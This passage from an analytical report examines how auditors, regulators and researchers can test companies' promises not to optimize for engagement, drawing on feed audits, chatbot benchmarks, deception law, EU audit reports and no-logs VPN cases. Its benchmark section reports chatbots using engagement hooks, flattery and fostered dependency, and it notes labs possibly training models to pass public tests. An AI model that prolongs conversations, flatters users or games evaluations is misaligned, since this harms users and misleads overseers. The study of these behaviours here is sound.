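the probability of each set of recommendations A when the auditor sets the user's feedback O instead of merely observing it. People who finish long videos on Lantern may get more of them because they also subscribe to channels that make them. Simply observing those people would not separate the two causes.

A researcher can test this with two groups of new accounts that subscribe to the same channels and never like anything. One group plays long videos to the end, and the other leaves after ten seconds. This is close to the test that Lantern's old formula failed, but that test changed only the record of minutes, while finishing a video also changes the record of completed videos.

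Feeds vary a lot anyway, so the groups have to be fairly large. If long videos made up 30% of one group's recommendations and 33% of the other's, the researcher would need about 3,800 recommendations from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if the videos within a feed resemble each other.

A positive result would show that watching affects the feed, but not why. Lantern might be trying to increase the minutes people watch, or it might be using those minutes to guess what each viewer will enjoy.

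Sharma and colleagues propose two measures that an auditor can estimate without seeing inside the system. Reachability is how much users can change their chance of getting a particular item by changing their own ratings, and stability is how little other people's ratings can change a user's recommendations. In their experiments, a standard recommender gave users better reachability but less stability than one based on a neural network. These measures could help an auditor test a promise that users control their feeds, but they don't identify what the recommender is built to increase.

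### Two objectives, one feed

Different objectives can produce the same behavior. Let S(v) be the satisfaction that Lantern predicts for a video v, and T(v) the minutes it predicts. If S and T rank the videos in the same order in every candidate set an auditor observes, both produce the same feeds, and collecting more sets like these won't show the auditor which one Lantern uses.

| Video | Predicted satisfaction (stars out of 5) | Predicted minutes |
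|---|---|---|
| Whale documentary | 4.6 | 18 |
| Cooking lesson | 4.3 | 12 |
| Football highlights | 3.8 | 7 |
| Prank clip | 2.9 | 2 |
| Added later: a celebrity feud | 2.4 | 25 |

With the first four videos, both feeds show the documentary, then the lesson, the highlights and the prank. Adding the feud makes the feeds differ, because it ranks last by satisfaction and first by minutes.

A product's behavior can also show roughly how a mixed objective weighs two quantities. Suppose Lantern ranks by S + wT, where w is the number of stars each minute adds to a video's score. If the feud appears below the prank clip, w must be less than about 0.02. If it appears between the lesson and the highlights, w is between 0.08 and 0.15. An auditor can't show that w is exactly zero, but can narrow the range by comparing videos that are nearly equal in satisfaction and far apart in length.

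In practice the auditor doesn't see Lantern's predictions. If the feud comes first, Lantern may be ranking by minutes, or it may have wrongly predicted that this viewer would give the feud five stars. A consistent bias toward long videos would be more suspicious than a single mistake, but a satisfaction model that relies heavily on viewing records could have that bias too.

### What Twitter's users said they wanted

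In their Twitter study, Milli and colleagues looked for real cases like the feud. In February 2023, their browser extension copied the top of each participant's engagement-based feed while an overlay hid the page to keep participants from reading the tweets early. They mixed these tweets with ones from the chronological feed and asked participants, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

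People rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, and rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Yet Twitter's own A/B tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site. The lower ratings for political tweets are strong evidence against any claim that the ranking gave people the political tweets they would have asked for.

The ratings are weaker evidence about what Twitter was trying to do, because a company that aimed at satisfaction but predicted it badly could have got similar ratings. Twitter's objective was known from other information. By April 2023 its algorithm was predicting ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would linger on a tweet for at least two minutes.

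Reasoning from an objective to behavior is also risky. Milli and colleagues expected the engagement-based feed to leave readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because they thought a company testing for retention would favor pleasant tweets. Readers did feel happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Their prediction was the only one of the study's five main hypotheses that failed.

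The researchers then built a third feed by ranking each reader's roughly 20 tweets according to the answers and keeping the top ten. This feed was less angry and less partisan than Twitter's. But most of the improvement came from removing attacks on the reader's own side and tweets by the reader's political opponents, while attacks on those opponents stayed about as common. The comparison was also unfair to Twitter, which did not have the answers when it ranked the tweets.

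The participants were not typical Twitter users. For example, 56% were Democrats, compared with 43% of Twitter users in a national survey. The algorithm also influenced the chronological feed, because people often follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them.

### When engagement falls by half

On September 10, 2026, Instagram head Adam Mosseri told Australian reporters that engagement can fall by as much as 50% when people use a chronological feed, and that satisfaction also drops sharply (Constantin, 2026, *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*). At the time, Australia was consulting on a law that would make platforms prompt users to turn off ranking. Mosseri also argued that the change would hurt creators who rely on the app to reach an audience (Hutchinson, 2026, *Instagram Chief warns against eliminating algorithms*).

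A fall of half doesn't prove that Instagram ranks for engagement, because a feed ranked purely by satisfaction could produce the same fall. Suppose Lantern ranks only by satisfaction, its candidate videos hold people for 6 minutes on average with a standard deviation of 4, and satisfaction has a correlation of 0.6 with viewing time. Under the same idealized assumptions as before, the most satisfying of 100 candidates holds people for about 12 minutes. If Lantern switched to choosing at random, viewing time would fall by about half, to 6 minutes, and satisfaction would fall as well.

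Ranking by minutes would make viewing fall further, from 16 minutes to 6, and satisfaction fall less, though still by a large amount. The size of the effect could therefore help distinguish the two objectives, but only for someone who knew how much the candidates varied and how strongly satisfaction correlated with viewing time.

The chronological feed that Australia's plan could bring back would contain only posts from accounts that people follow. Switching to it would remove recommended posts from strangers as well as change the order, so the switch would not show the effect of ranking alone. Mosseri said such a feed fills up with posts from companies, brands and publishers. Constantin replies that they post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. If that is right, a short test would make chronological feeds look worse than they would be after a few years.

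Mosseri's figure shows that Instagram would lose a lot by giving up ranking. This is evidence that Instagram has a motive to optimize for engagement, but not that it decided to. Constantin points out that Australian legislators regard time on the platform as part of the harm, so a fall in engagement is close to what they want. The fall in satisfaction is a better argument for Instagram, though the Twitter study found that users barely preferred the ranked feed.

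### Testing whether chatbots try to keep people talking

*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), an early test of chatbots, defined "user retention" as trying to foster a sense of friendship. The test sent 660 prompts designed to provoke manipulative behavior to 14 models from 2024 or earlier, and three of those models also judged the replies. User retention was reported in 77% of replies to the relevant prompts, ranging from 41% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 97% for Llama 3 70B. This definition has little to do with time, so a chatbot could avoid the behavior and still end every answer with an unnecessary question.

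*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the promises that AI labs make. One of its nine requirements forbids "engagement hooks", tactics that extend a conversation, encourage return visits or foster emotional dependency beyond what the user asked for. The paper tests 26 models on 969 opening messages, 322 from real ChatGPT conversations and 647 rewritten from real messages. Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's company xAI, failed 13.8% of the checks, GPT-6 Astra 19.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 28.6%. Nineteen months earlier, Grok 3 had failed 67.3%.

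These totals count violations of all nine requirements, including flattery and failing to admit to being an AI, so they are not rates of engagement-seeking. They also overstate how often violations occur in ordinary use, because the researchers chose messages that had led older models to commit them. The totals don't match the companies' promises either. Anthropic gave up advertising partly to avoid an incentive to seek engagement, but its model did worse than the one from OpenAI, which sells ads. A low score is reasonable evidence that a chatbot rarely behaves in these ways, whatever its maker intended.

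Chat logs from real users can show which behaviors are associated with long conversations. Moore, Mehta and colleagues (2026) found in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* that conversations continued more than twice as long on average after either the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest. But an infatuated user may keep writing whatever the chatbot does, so this correlation doesn't show that chatbots use romance to prolong conversations.

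A more direct test would measure whether a model prolongs conversations without helping more. A program would play a user with a fixed task, such as repairing a spreadsheet, and leave when the task was done. The researcher would score the result, count the turns and note whether the model tried to keep the conversation going after the task was done. *ConDABench* (2025) includes part of this test, using a simulated user and data analysis tasks. It found that GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.5-preview were about as accurate as other strong models but had much longer conversations, while Gemini 1.5 Pro had long sessions and lower scores.

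Suppose a chatbot solves 80% of tasks in an average of four turns, and its successor solves 80% in six. The extra turns may be padding, or the successor may need to ask what the user means. A researcher could check by running each task again with a simulated user who answers every question with "Just do your best." If the successor still solves 80%, the questions weren't helping, which would refute a claim that it never prolongs conversations needlessly. The test would not reveal the cause, which could be that the company favored return visits when deciding which versions to launch, or that a grader gave higher scores to thorough-sounding answers.

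Researchers should run such tests in the app people actually use, because companies add private instructions to the models in their products. Kran and colleagues could not systematically test the effects of these instructions.

### When the platform adapts to the test

Once a test is public, a company can train its model to pass it. Huang and colleagues published their opening messages in May 2026, four months before Grok 4.7 and GPT-6 Astra came out, but kept 229 longer conversations secret to check for such training. The same two models also had the lowest violation rates on the secret conversations, at 20.1% and 24.0%, so their improvement was not limited to the published messages.

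Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Gaming the Metric, Not the Harm*, ask when a safety metric still guarantees a limit on harm if the platform does its best to game it. They consider a platform that can present the same content in several versions, such as with different captions or thumbnails. Suppose a regulator scores each of Lantern's recommendations from 0 to 1 for apparent harm and requires an average of at most 0.20. One harmful video has two versions, which score 0.85 and 0.10. Lantern could recommend nothing but the second version to every user and still pass, with an average of 0.10.

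Their remedy is to group equivalent versions and give every version the highest score in its group. Both versions of the harmful video then count as 0.85. Let H be the share of recommendations that are harmful, M the average score and α the lowest group score of any harmful content. Every harmful recommendation adds at least α to the total, so M ≥ αH, and therefore

H ≤ M/α.

With M at most 0.20 and α = 0.85, no more than 23.5% of recommendations can be harmful. Under the original scores, α would be 0.10 and the limit would be 200%, which rules out nothing.

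Auditors will sometimes mislabel content or group it wrongly, so Burnat and Davidson add an allowance for error. If errors could affect at most 5% of recommendations, the limit would rise to 28.5%. The allowance has to cover the worst case, not just the average error rate, because a platform could concentrate its recommendations on the videos the auditor had mislabeled.

The paper tests the method only on synthetic data, and its proof assumes that the platform can't invent versions outside the published groups, though a real platform probably could. Under the proof's assumptions, the guarantee holds whatever the platform is trying to maximize, so the regulator doesn't have to infer an objective.

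### Which claims behavior can test

A product's behavior can refute a broad claim about what it does. Comparing two groups of test accounts could disprove "watching a video never affects your feed", and one transcript could disprove "our assistant never asks you to stay". A claim such as "we rank only by satisfaction" is harder to refute, because the company can blame unsatisfying recommendations on poor predictions. An auditor would need separate evidence that the predictions were good.

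Behavior can support narrower claims. If thousands of recommendations to test accounts showed no effect of watch time, outsiders could reasonably conclude that any effect on new accounts' home feeds was small that week. This evidence would become less useful with every release, and it would not cover the product's notifications.

Outsiders cannot check claims about data collection, staff goals or launch decisions from a product's behavior. Lantern could release the same app whether or not it paid its designers a bonus for the minutes users spend in it. Outsiders also cannot tell from a model's answers whether a grader saw its written reasoning, because testing this requires altering the reasoning and repeating the scoring inside the lab.

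OpenAI's statement "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" could fall into either group. If it means that ChatGPT doesn't pad its conversations, a few hundred scripted tasks could provide good evidence for or against it. But if it means that OpenAI doesn't consider time spent when deciding which version to launch, no number of conversations with ChatGPT could show whether it's true.

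## Legal duties and audits with access to company records

Finding out how OpenAI chooses which version of ChatGPT to launch requires an inside audit, in which someone is given access to the company's documents, code, logs or staff. Companies seldom volunteer that access, so outsiders usually get it through an investigation, a lawsuit or a regulator. The promise itself can be the basis for legal action, because a company that misdescribes its product to consumers may be breaking the law.

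### When a broken promise is deception

A blog post is rarely a contract, so a user who feels misled by one usually can't sue for breach. Regulators in the United States rely on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices." The FTC (1983) explained its three-element test for deception in a letter to a congressional committee, and the FTC (2016) restated it.

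- The company made a statement, left something out or did something that is likely to mislead.
- It is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably in the circumstances.
- The point is material, meaning that it would probably affect consumers' conduct or decisions about a product.

The FTC doesn't have to prove that the statement deceived anyone. If a company directs a claim at a particular group, the agency considers how a reasonable member of that group would understand it, which matters for promises about teenagers. Its examples of deceptive practices include failing to perform promised services.

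Suppose Lantern goes back to ranking by minutes but leaves its pledge on its website. The pledge then misleads everyone who reads it. If Lantern deletes the pledge the same day it changes the ranking, the case is harder, because new users see no false statement and the pledge was true when Lantern made it.

OpenAI's sentence "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT" is an express claim. The FTC presumes that express claims are material, and OpenAI published this one among principles meant to reassure people about advertising. The dispute would be over what "optimize" means. An engineer might think it refers to training rewards, while a parent might think the sentence means that OpenAI doesn't try to keep her son chatting. If a claim has two reasonable readings and one is false, the company is liable for the false one. If a survey showed that many people read the sentence as the parent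 does, a memo showing that OpenAI rejected a version of ChatGPT because sessions got shorter would be strong evidence of deception.

The same memo would be weak evidence against OpenAI's August 2025 statement that it cared more about whether people left having done what they came for. OpenAI could reject one version because it shortened sessions and still care more about finished tasks overall. To disprove the statement, a regulator would have to compare how much each aim influenced many decisions, and there is no agreed unit for that comparison.

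Suppose Lantern adds a chat assistant and scores each proposed change to it by

score = 3·F + 2·T,

where F is the change in the share of users who finish their task, in percentage points, and T is the change in time spent, in percent. Lantern releases every change with a positive score. "We do not optimize for time spent" is false, because T can change the decision. "We care more about finished tasks" looks true, because 3 is more than 2. But suppose a typical proposal moves finished tasks by 0.2 points and time spent by 1%. The typical effect on tasks is then worth 0.6 and the typical effect on time is worth 2. If the two effects are independent, time spent accounts for 92% of the variation in scores and so decides most launches. Lantern's lawyers could cite the weights and a regulator could cite the 92%, and both would be describing the same rule correctly.

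Softer wording such as "care more" doesn't fully protect a company. The FTC reads a claim in the context of the whole document, and OpenAI's sentence began with "Instead of measuring success by time spent or clicks," a factual statement that records could contradict. A company would also struggle to defend a claim to care more about finished tasks if it paid bonuses for time spent and didn't measure finished tasks. Still, a cautious lawyer would choose "care more," so a flat denial deserves more weight.

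### What the states accuse OpenAI of misrepresenting

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It obtains an order first, and can fine the company if it violates that order. Many state consumer protection laws allow penalties without a prior order, and New Mexico won a $375 million verdict against Meta under such a law.

On October 14, 2026, eight states sued OpenAI under such laws, each in its own courts. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) describes the New Mexico case as the states' template and suggests the outcome may depend on whether judges and juries believe OpenAI told the truth about its product.

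The main assurance in dispute is that ChatGPT is safe. The states argue that OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable and engaging to win users' trust, then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions and giving dangerous medical advice. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT at times discourages teenagers from sharing information with their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Florida sued separately in June, and its Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) opens by disputing an assurance about parental controls.

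In the reported claims, the states do not accuse OpenAI of lying about time spent. Their case against Meta had a similar focus, since the California Attorney General described it as partly about misleading the public on the existence and severity of risks. A jury could therefore decide that OpenAI overstated ChatGPT's safety without considering how the company chooses between versions. But the states also allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be engaging, which gives them a reason to request launch records, including those for HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o.

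OpenAI replied in part that teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity. The average is mildly reassuring, but it reveals little about the heaviest users. If 98% of teenagers spent ten minutes a day and 2% spent four hours, the average would be 14.6 minutes. The reply also confirms that OpenAI calculates time spent by age group, and its promise not to optimize for time allows this.

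An investigation that began in June comes closer to that promise. *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing* (Harvey, 2026) reports that New York's attorney general served OpenAI with a subpoena on June 12 on behalf of 42 states. The subpoena demands records on sycophancy and on how the company keeps users engaged. According to ConsumerAffairs' *States are probing OpenAI’s impact on children and vulnerable users*, it also covers user retention and the internal policies that govern the company's models. Attorneys general can issue such subpoenas before they sue, so they can seek internal records years earlier than Kaley's lawyers obtained Meta's. But the public may never see those records unless a case follows.

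### Laws that restrict the design itself

Deception law lets a company optimize for anything as long as it doesn't mislead people about what it is optimizing for. Some newer laws apply whatever the company has said.

| Law | Legal test | Status | Evidence a regulator would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York's SAFE for Kids Act | Does a minor's feed depend on that minor's data without a parent's consent? | Final rules published July 2026, with compliance due January 25, 2027 | Paired test accounts and a list of ranking inputs |
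| California's SB 976 | Much the same | Signed in 2024; a federal appeals court left most of it standing in September 2025 | The same, plus records of how the platform determines age, a duty that starts in 2027 |
| California's SB 243 and New York's Article 47, on companion chatbots | Does the product meet the definition, and does it give the required notices and respond to suicidal users? | Article 47 in force since November 2025, SB 243 since January 2026 | Transcripts and written safety procedures |
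| China's draft rules on humanlike AI services | Has the provider made dependence a design goal? | Published for comment in December 2025 | Planning documents and goals |
| The EU's Digital Services Act, applied to addictive design | Has a very large platform assessed and reduced the risks to users' well-being? | Preliminary finding against TikTok in February 2026 | Risk assessments and data on compulsive use |

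The New York rules restrict feeds based on a child's previous likes or engagement and bar notifications between midnight and 6 a.m. (Vielkind, 2026, *NY social media users face age authentication requirement starting in January*). MediaPost's *NY Social Media Restrictions Take Effect In January* (2026) describes the restriction as covering recommendations based on minors' personal data. A parent can consent to such a feed (Kalau, 2026, *New York's SAFE for Kids rules will restrict addictive algorithmic feeds*).

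This test depends on which data the feed uses, regardless of what the feed is built to increase. Lantern could show every teenager the videos with the longest average watch time among all its users. That feed would apparently pass, even though it ranks videos purely by watch time, because it uses no data about the teenager watching. A feed that used a teenager's own survey answers to find videos she would be glad to have seen would probably need her parent's consent.

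The rule is easier to test than a promise about objectives because the platform's reason for using the viewing record hardly matters. Testers can create two accounts for imaginary 14-year-olds, finish long videos on one and skip them on the other, and check whether this makes the feeds differ.

California's law also required platforms to hide like counts from minors by default. The appeals court blocked that part because it probably violated the First Amendment. Meta later accepted the same default in its settlement with the states, so a company can sometimes agree in a settlement to a requirement that a legislature can't impose.

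New York's law defines a companion chatbot as one that retains information across sessions, asks unprompted questions about emotions and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining companion chatbot*). California's law defines it as a system that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship. Both laws exclude customer service bots and systems marketed for efficiency or technical help.

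Neither law limits what the company may aim for. An early version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that provision. A companion app could set its staff a goal of two hours per user per day and comply with both laws, as long as it gave the notices and handled suicidal users properly. This is a large omission, because Rijo considers the depth and duration of the relationship to be the industry's commercial metric.

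China's draft comes closest to regulating the target. It would forbid providers from designing services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. It would also require a reminder after two hours of continuous use. Under such a rule, a plan with a phase called "Make people addicted," like the one for Microsoft's Scout, would be close to direct evidence of a violation. But a company could release whichever versions bring people back most often without writing down that it wants them to become dependent. In that case, a regulator would need the launch records as well as the plans.

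The European Commission's preliminary finding on TikTok concerns endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations. The Commission criticized TikTok for disregarding signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors used the app at night and how often people opened it. A final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A platform that had kept a promise never to measure time spent would struggle to answer this criticism because it would lack the data to assess the risk.

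### What auditors inspected under the Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act also requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. These audits could expose a false promise about ranking, because auditors check whether a platform's terms and conditions state the main parameters that determine what its recommender systems show. Those parameters must include the "most significant" criteria. If Lantern's terms left out watch time while its formula relied on it, an auditor who compared the two would find a violation. However, the law does not define which criteria are the most significant, so a platform has some room to leave one out.

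*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) examined the first published audit reports for YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, which covered August 2023 to June 2024. It compared how the auditors said they had checked three duties. Ernst & Young (EY) audited Google's and Meta's platforms, and KPMG audited TikTok.

| Duty | YouTube | Facebook and Instagram | TikTok |
|---|---|---|---|
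| Let users change how the feed is ranked | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Confirmed that the option was available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence to assess all the changes during the period |
| Show minors no ads based on profiling | Reported "reasonable accuracy" in telling minors from adults, without figures | Accepted the age that users had stated | Gave no opinion on the wider duty to protect minors, because of an open Commission case |
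| Target no ads using sensitive data, such as health | Confirmed that advertisers could not select such categories | Noted that advertisers were responsible by contract for their data | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

The auditors left out most of what someone checking a promise about optimization would want. They did not measure how much the options changed the feed. For YouTube, EY concluded that a user's choices "influence" the main parameters, which would be true even if the influence were very small. Solarova and colleagues point out that checking whether a non-profiling feed exists can't show whether it stops using people's behavior. Blocking keywords and sensitive categories has a similar weakness, since an advertiser may reach the same people through innocent-looking interests.

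The reports on Facebook and Instagram were nearly identical, although the two apps have different users and are used differently. KPMG was more open about what it could not establish about TikTok, and it gave TikTok negative conclusions on those points. YouTube and Meta received positive conclusions on comparable questions, with little published evidence. If this pattern continues, auditors will have a reason not to disclose the limits of their work, particularly because the platforms pay them.

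These criticisms are based on four public reports. The platforms also have confidential annexes, which may describe more thorough tests, and an auditor may have done more or less than its report describes. Later annual audits may be better.

Part of the problem is that the firms took their methods from financial auditing. Their standard allows them to inspect records, watch a procedure, question staff, get confirmation from third parties and repeat a procedure themselves. A bookkeeping control that works today will probably work tomorrow, but a recommender may change after its next round of training. Company explanations can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite research in which TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos shown to test accounts that had never commented on anything.

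One proposal is to add simulated users, which would help with checking ranking but not staff goals. Repeating a procedure is probably the most useful technique for checking a promise about watch time, because an auditor inside the company could rerun the ranking with altered watch times.

The Act also lets the Commission and national regulators order a platform to explain how its recommender works and how staff test it, and to hand over data needed to check compliance. Since October 2025, researchers approved by a national regulator have been able to request unpublished data to study systemic risks in the EU, including risks to well-being. A researcher could plausibly ask for A/B test results that show how design changes affect teenagers' use at night. The platform can ask the regulator to change a request that would expose trade secrets or weaken security, and it may well describe its launch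 rules as a trade secret. The request must also concern a systemic risk, so wanting to know whether a company has kept a promise would not be enough.

### Auditors at Meta and the AI labs

Meta's settlement gives its auditor broader access than the published European reports describe. According to *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026), the auditor can examine raw data, internal documents and communications. The auditor reports concerns directly to a committee of state attorneys general. Meta must draw up a plan to correct any material weakness, but the auditor's other recommendations are not binding. Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit, expects that the states will have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents would have to take the results on trust.

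The audit is also limited to what Meta agreed to do. The Center for Digital Democracy, a privacy group, complains in *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) that the terms do not change the advertising business that gives Meta a reason to hold young people's attention. Checks on features such as hidden like counts are also some way off, because Meta's six-month period for making its product changes began only in late August, according to PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

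AI labs have no comparable court-ordered auditor, so they negotiate access with evaluators they choose. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control," and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) quotes people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies have privately sought significant control over what evaluators publish.

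The companies worry that evaluators who work inside a lab could carry its secrets to a rival. Proposed precautions include having lab employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. Both could prevent leaks, but staff may be less frank with an evaluator while a colleague is watching, and a ban on working at two labs would make it harder to compare the labs.

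A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that information the labs consider valuable can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. For example, OpenAI accidentally graded written reasoning, and Redwood's reviewer could not learn how much training the error had affected. A reasonable rule would let the lab withhold the exact figure from the public but require it to show the figure to the evaluator, who would have to publish whether it supports the lab's conclusion.

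The dispute, as reported, is about who controls publication and does not involve optimization targets. A review of a model's risks could naturally include what its graders received, because that affects how far anyone can trust the model's reasoning. The review would be less likely to include a target for the number of daily users, unless the lab and the evaluator agreed to treat dependence on a chatbot as a risk.

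Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, have also agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, under a voluntary accord with the White House. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The announced commitments do not mention optimization targets, but the standards could cover them, for example by requiring each company to record which signals its graders receive and which metrics can block a launch.

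### Records an auditor should request

To check a promise not to measure or optimize a quantity, an auditor would need records from several parts of the company, because each part's records show a different use of that quantity. An independent board like the one Zoë Hitzig proposes for companies that sell ads would need the same records.

| Record | Use it would expose | Sign that something is missing |
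|---|---|---|
| Goal documents for every product team, with earlier drafts | Setting the number as a goal | A performance review mentions a goal that appears in none of the documents |
| Bonus criteria and the written reasons for ratings | Rewarding staff for the number, even without an official goal | Ratings rise with minutes among teams whose other results are similar |
| Launch decisions, including rejections, with all the metrics from each A/B test | Using the number to choose what to release | The testing software lists an experiment that has no recorded decision |
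| Ranking weights and inputs, with the date of each change | Feeding the number to a ranking algorithm | Scores recalculated from the weights don't reproduce the order users saw |
| Grader inputs, with the score each one received | Feeding the number, or a model's written reasoning, to training | Computing logs show more grader runs than the company has supplied inputs |
| Data schemas, which list the tables and columns in the company's databases, and the queries behind its dashboards | Collecting the number and reporting it to managers | A dashboard query uses a column that the schema doesn't list |

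The auditor should ask for rejected launches as well as approved ones, because records of approved launches alone could hide a veto on changes that reduce minutes of use. The request should also use the company's own names for its metrics, since an auditor who asks for "time spent" may not receive a document about "session depth." The data schemas are the best place to start to find them.

An auditor can estimate how many records are missing by comparing two incomplete lists. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake. Suppose Lantern hands over records of 300 launch decisions, and the auditor finds 60 launches mentioned in a random sample of staff messages. If only 48 of the 60 are among the 300, Lantern has probably supplied about 80% of its decisions, which would put the total around 375, with 75 missing. With a sample of 60, anywhere from 40 to 140 decisions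 could be missing, but Lantern would have to explain even 40.

The estimate assumes that staff were equally likely to mention the launches Lantern supplied and the ones it withheld. If staff avoided writing about the embarrassing ones, the real gap would be larger than 75. The auditor could reduce this problem by compiling the second list from interviews with former employees, who have less reason to protect the company and may remember launches that nobody wanted to put in writing.

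## Technical proof that data were not collected or not used

Because internal records and former employees' memories can be incomplete, some companies offer evidence that depends less on anyone's honesty. They build products that cannot keep certain data, or they let outsiders check which software is running. Promises not to collect data have been tested the longest, because police and prosecutors keep asking for the data.

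### Signal's answers to subpoenas

The messaging app Signal encrypts messages, calls, contacts and groups end to end, so only users' own devices can read them. It also promises to keep almost no other data. In the first half of 2016, Signal received a grand jury subpoena about two users and said it could supply only the time a user registered and the date they last connected. In Signal's *Response to Order Under 18 U.S.C. §§ 2703(d) & 3512* (2021), its lawyers told federal prosecutors in California that it held only those same two items for any account.

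Two more subpoenas, both from Washington, D.C., became public in 2026. The first, which Signal (2026) published in March, covered 37 phone numbers. Seven had no account, Signal had no data from the period in question for another 24, and it supplied data for the remaining six. The missing data for the 24 numbers fit the company's description of its records. If Signal keeps only the latest connection date, it would have no data from the period for someone who joined before it began and kept using the app after it ended. The second subpoena named four numbers, one of which had an account. Prosecutors also wanted the time of the last connection, but Signal stores only the date, according to *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats* (2026).

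In these replies, Signal told prosecutors what data it had, but nobody searched its servers to see whether it had more. Still, a false reply could bring criminal charges, and Signal's answers have stayed the same for ten years.

Google DeepMind checked a different part of the promise in November 2026. Its AI agents wrote machine-checked proofs about the compiled code that handles Signal's one-to-one chats. The proofs assume an attacker who controls the network and the servers, so they support the claim that Signal can't read those messages. They don't cover the software on the servers, so they can't show whether Signal records who connects and when.

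### VPNs that promise "no logs"

A virtual private network, or VPN, sends customers' traffic through its own servers, so websites receive the VPN's internet address instead of the customer's. Many VPN companies promise not to log what customers do.

In May 2016, the US Department of Homeland Security asked the owner of IPVanish, one such VPN, to identify the user of a certain internet address. "We do not log any usage information," the company replied. After a second summons in June, it handed over the customer's name, email address, home internet address and connection times, according to TorrentFreak's *IPVanish “No-Logging” VPN Led Homeland Security to Comcast User*. The firm that later bought IPVanish said it could "only surmise" that this was a one-time order from the authorities. The company's first reply reads much like one of Signal's, which is a good reason not to treat a single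 such reply as proof.

An FBI affidavit in the Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* against a stalking suspect states that PureVPN had linked one customer to internet addresses at his home and workplace. PureVPN insisted that it had honored its no-logs promise because it did not record which sites people visited. But it did record customers' addresses and connection times, and TorrentFreak's *PureVPN Explains How It Helped the FBI Catch a Cyberstalker* (2017) describes why those records were enough to identify the customer. If Gmail's records show a login from a PureVPN address at 10:22, PureVPN's records show which customer was using that address then.

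The clearest exposure came from a leak in July 2020, when researchers found an open database that seven "no-log" VPNs shared. They installed one of the apps, UFO VPN, connected to servers around the world, and then found their own email address, internet address and choice of server in the database (WeLiveSecurity, 2020). Because the researchers had created this activity themselves, nobody could attribute the records to another service. The other six VPNs probably logged their users too, but the researchers tested only one.

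Evidence in a VPN's favor is harder to interpret. Private Internet Access could tell the FBI only that the IP addresses in one case were from the US east coast, according to a complaint quoted in Slashdot's *VPN Provider's No-Logging Claims Tested In FBI Case*. Turkish investigators found nothing useful on a server they seized from ExpressVPN, according to Comparitech's *ExpressVPN server seized in Turkey verifies no logs claim*. Swedish police came to Mullvad's office with a warrant for customer data but left after the company showed them how its service worked.

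Authorities have seized servers from another VPN, Windscribe, at least twice. TechRadar's *Windscribe VPN servers seized by authorities were not encrypted* reports that servers taken in Ukraine held a private key that someone could have used to impersonate Windscribe and read customers' traffic. After Dutch authorities took a server in February 2026, Windscribe said they would find no logs because the server kept everything in temporary memory, which empties when the power goes off. TechRadar's *Dutch authorities seized one of Windscribe VPN's servers* (2026) quotes security researcher John Scott-Railton, who points out that police can remove a server without cutting its power. A seizure done that way would be a better test, because investigators could see what the memory held.

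| Case | What it proved | What it covered |
|---|---|---|
| IPVanish, 2016 | The company had connection records after denying it | One customer in May 2016 |
| Private Internet Access, 2016 | The company did not identify the customer | The addresses in one investigation |
| ExpressVPN, 2017 | Investigators found nothing useful | One server in January 2017 |
| PureVPN, 2017 | The company kept addresses and connection times | One customer |
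| UFO VPN, 2020 | The company logged the researchers' test | One shared database, closed on July 15, 2020 |
| Windscribe, 2021 | The servers held an unencrypted private key | Two servers in Ukraine |
| Mullvad, 2023 | The police accepted the company's demonstration | No servers, because police took nothing |
| Windscribe, 2026 | Nothing by itself, since the police had yet to analyze the server | One server in the Netherlands |

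One exposed log is enough to disprove a promise not to keep logs, but a server found empty is evidence only about that machine on that day. If a VPN provider logged traffic on 5% of its servers, seizing one at random would miss the logging 95% of the time. Audits are also limited to particular dates. For example, an assurance report on the servers of ExpressVPN (2023) describes the company's controls "as of 12 December 2023."

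### How a device can check a server's software

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* states that researchers generally have no way to verify a cloud AI service's promise not to log certain data. A company can solve much of this problem by letting each user's device check the server's software before sending any data.

1. The company publishes its source code, so that outsiders can look for anything that records the data.
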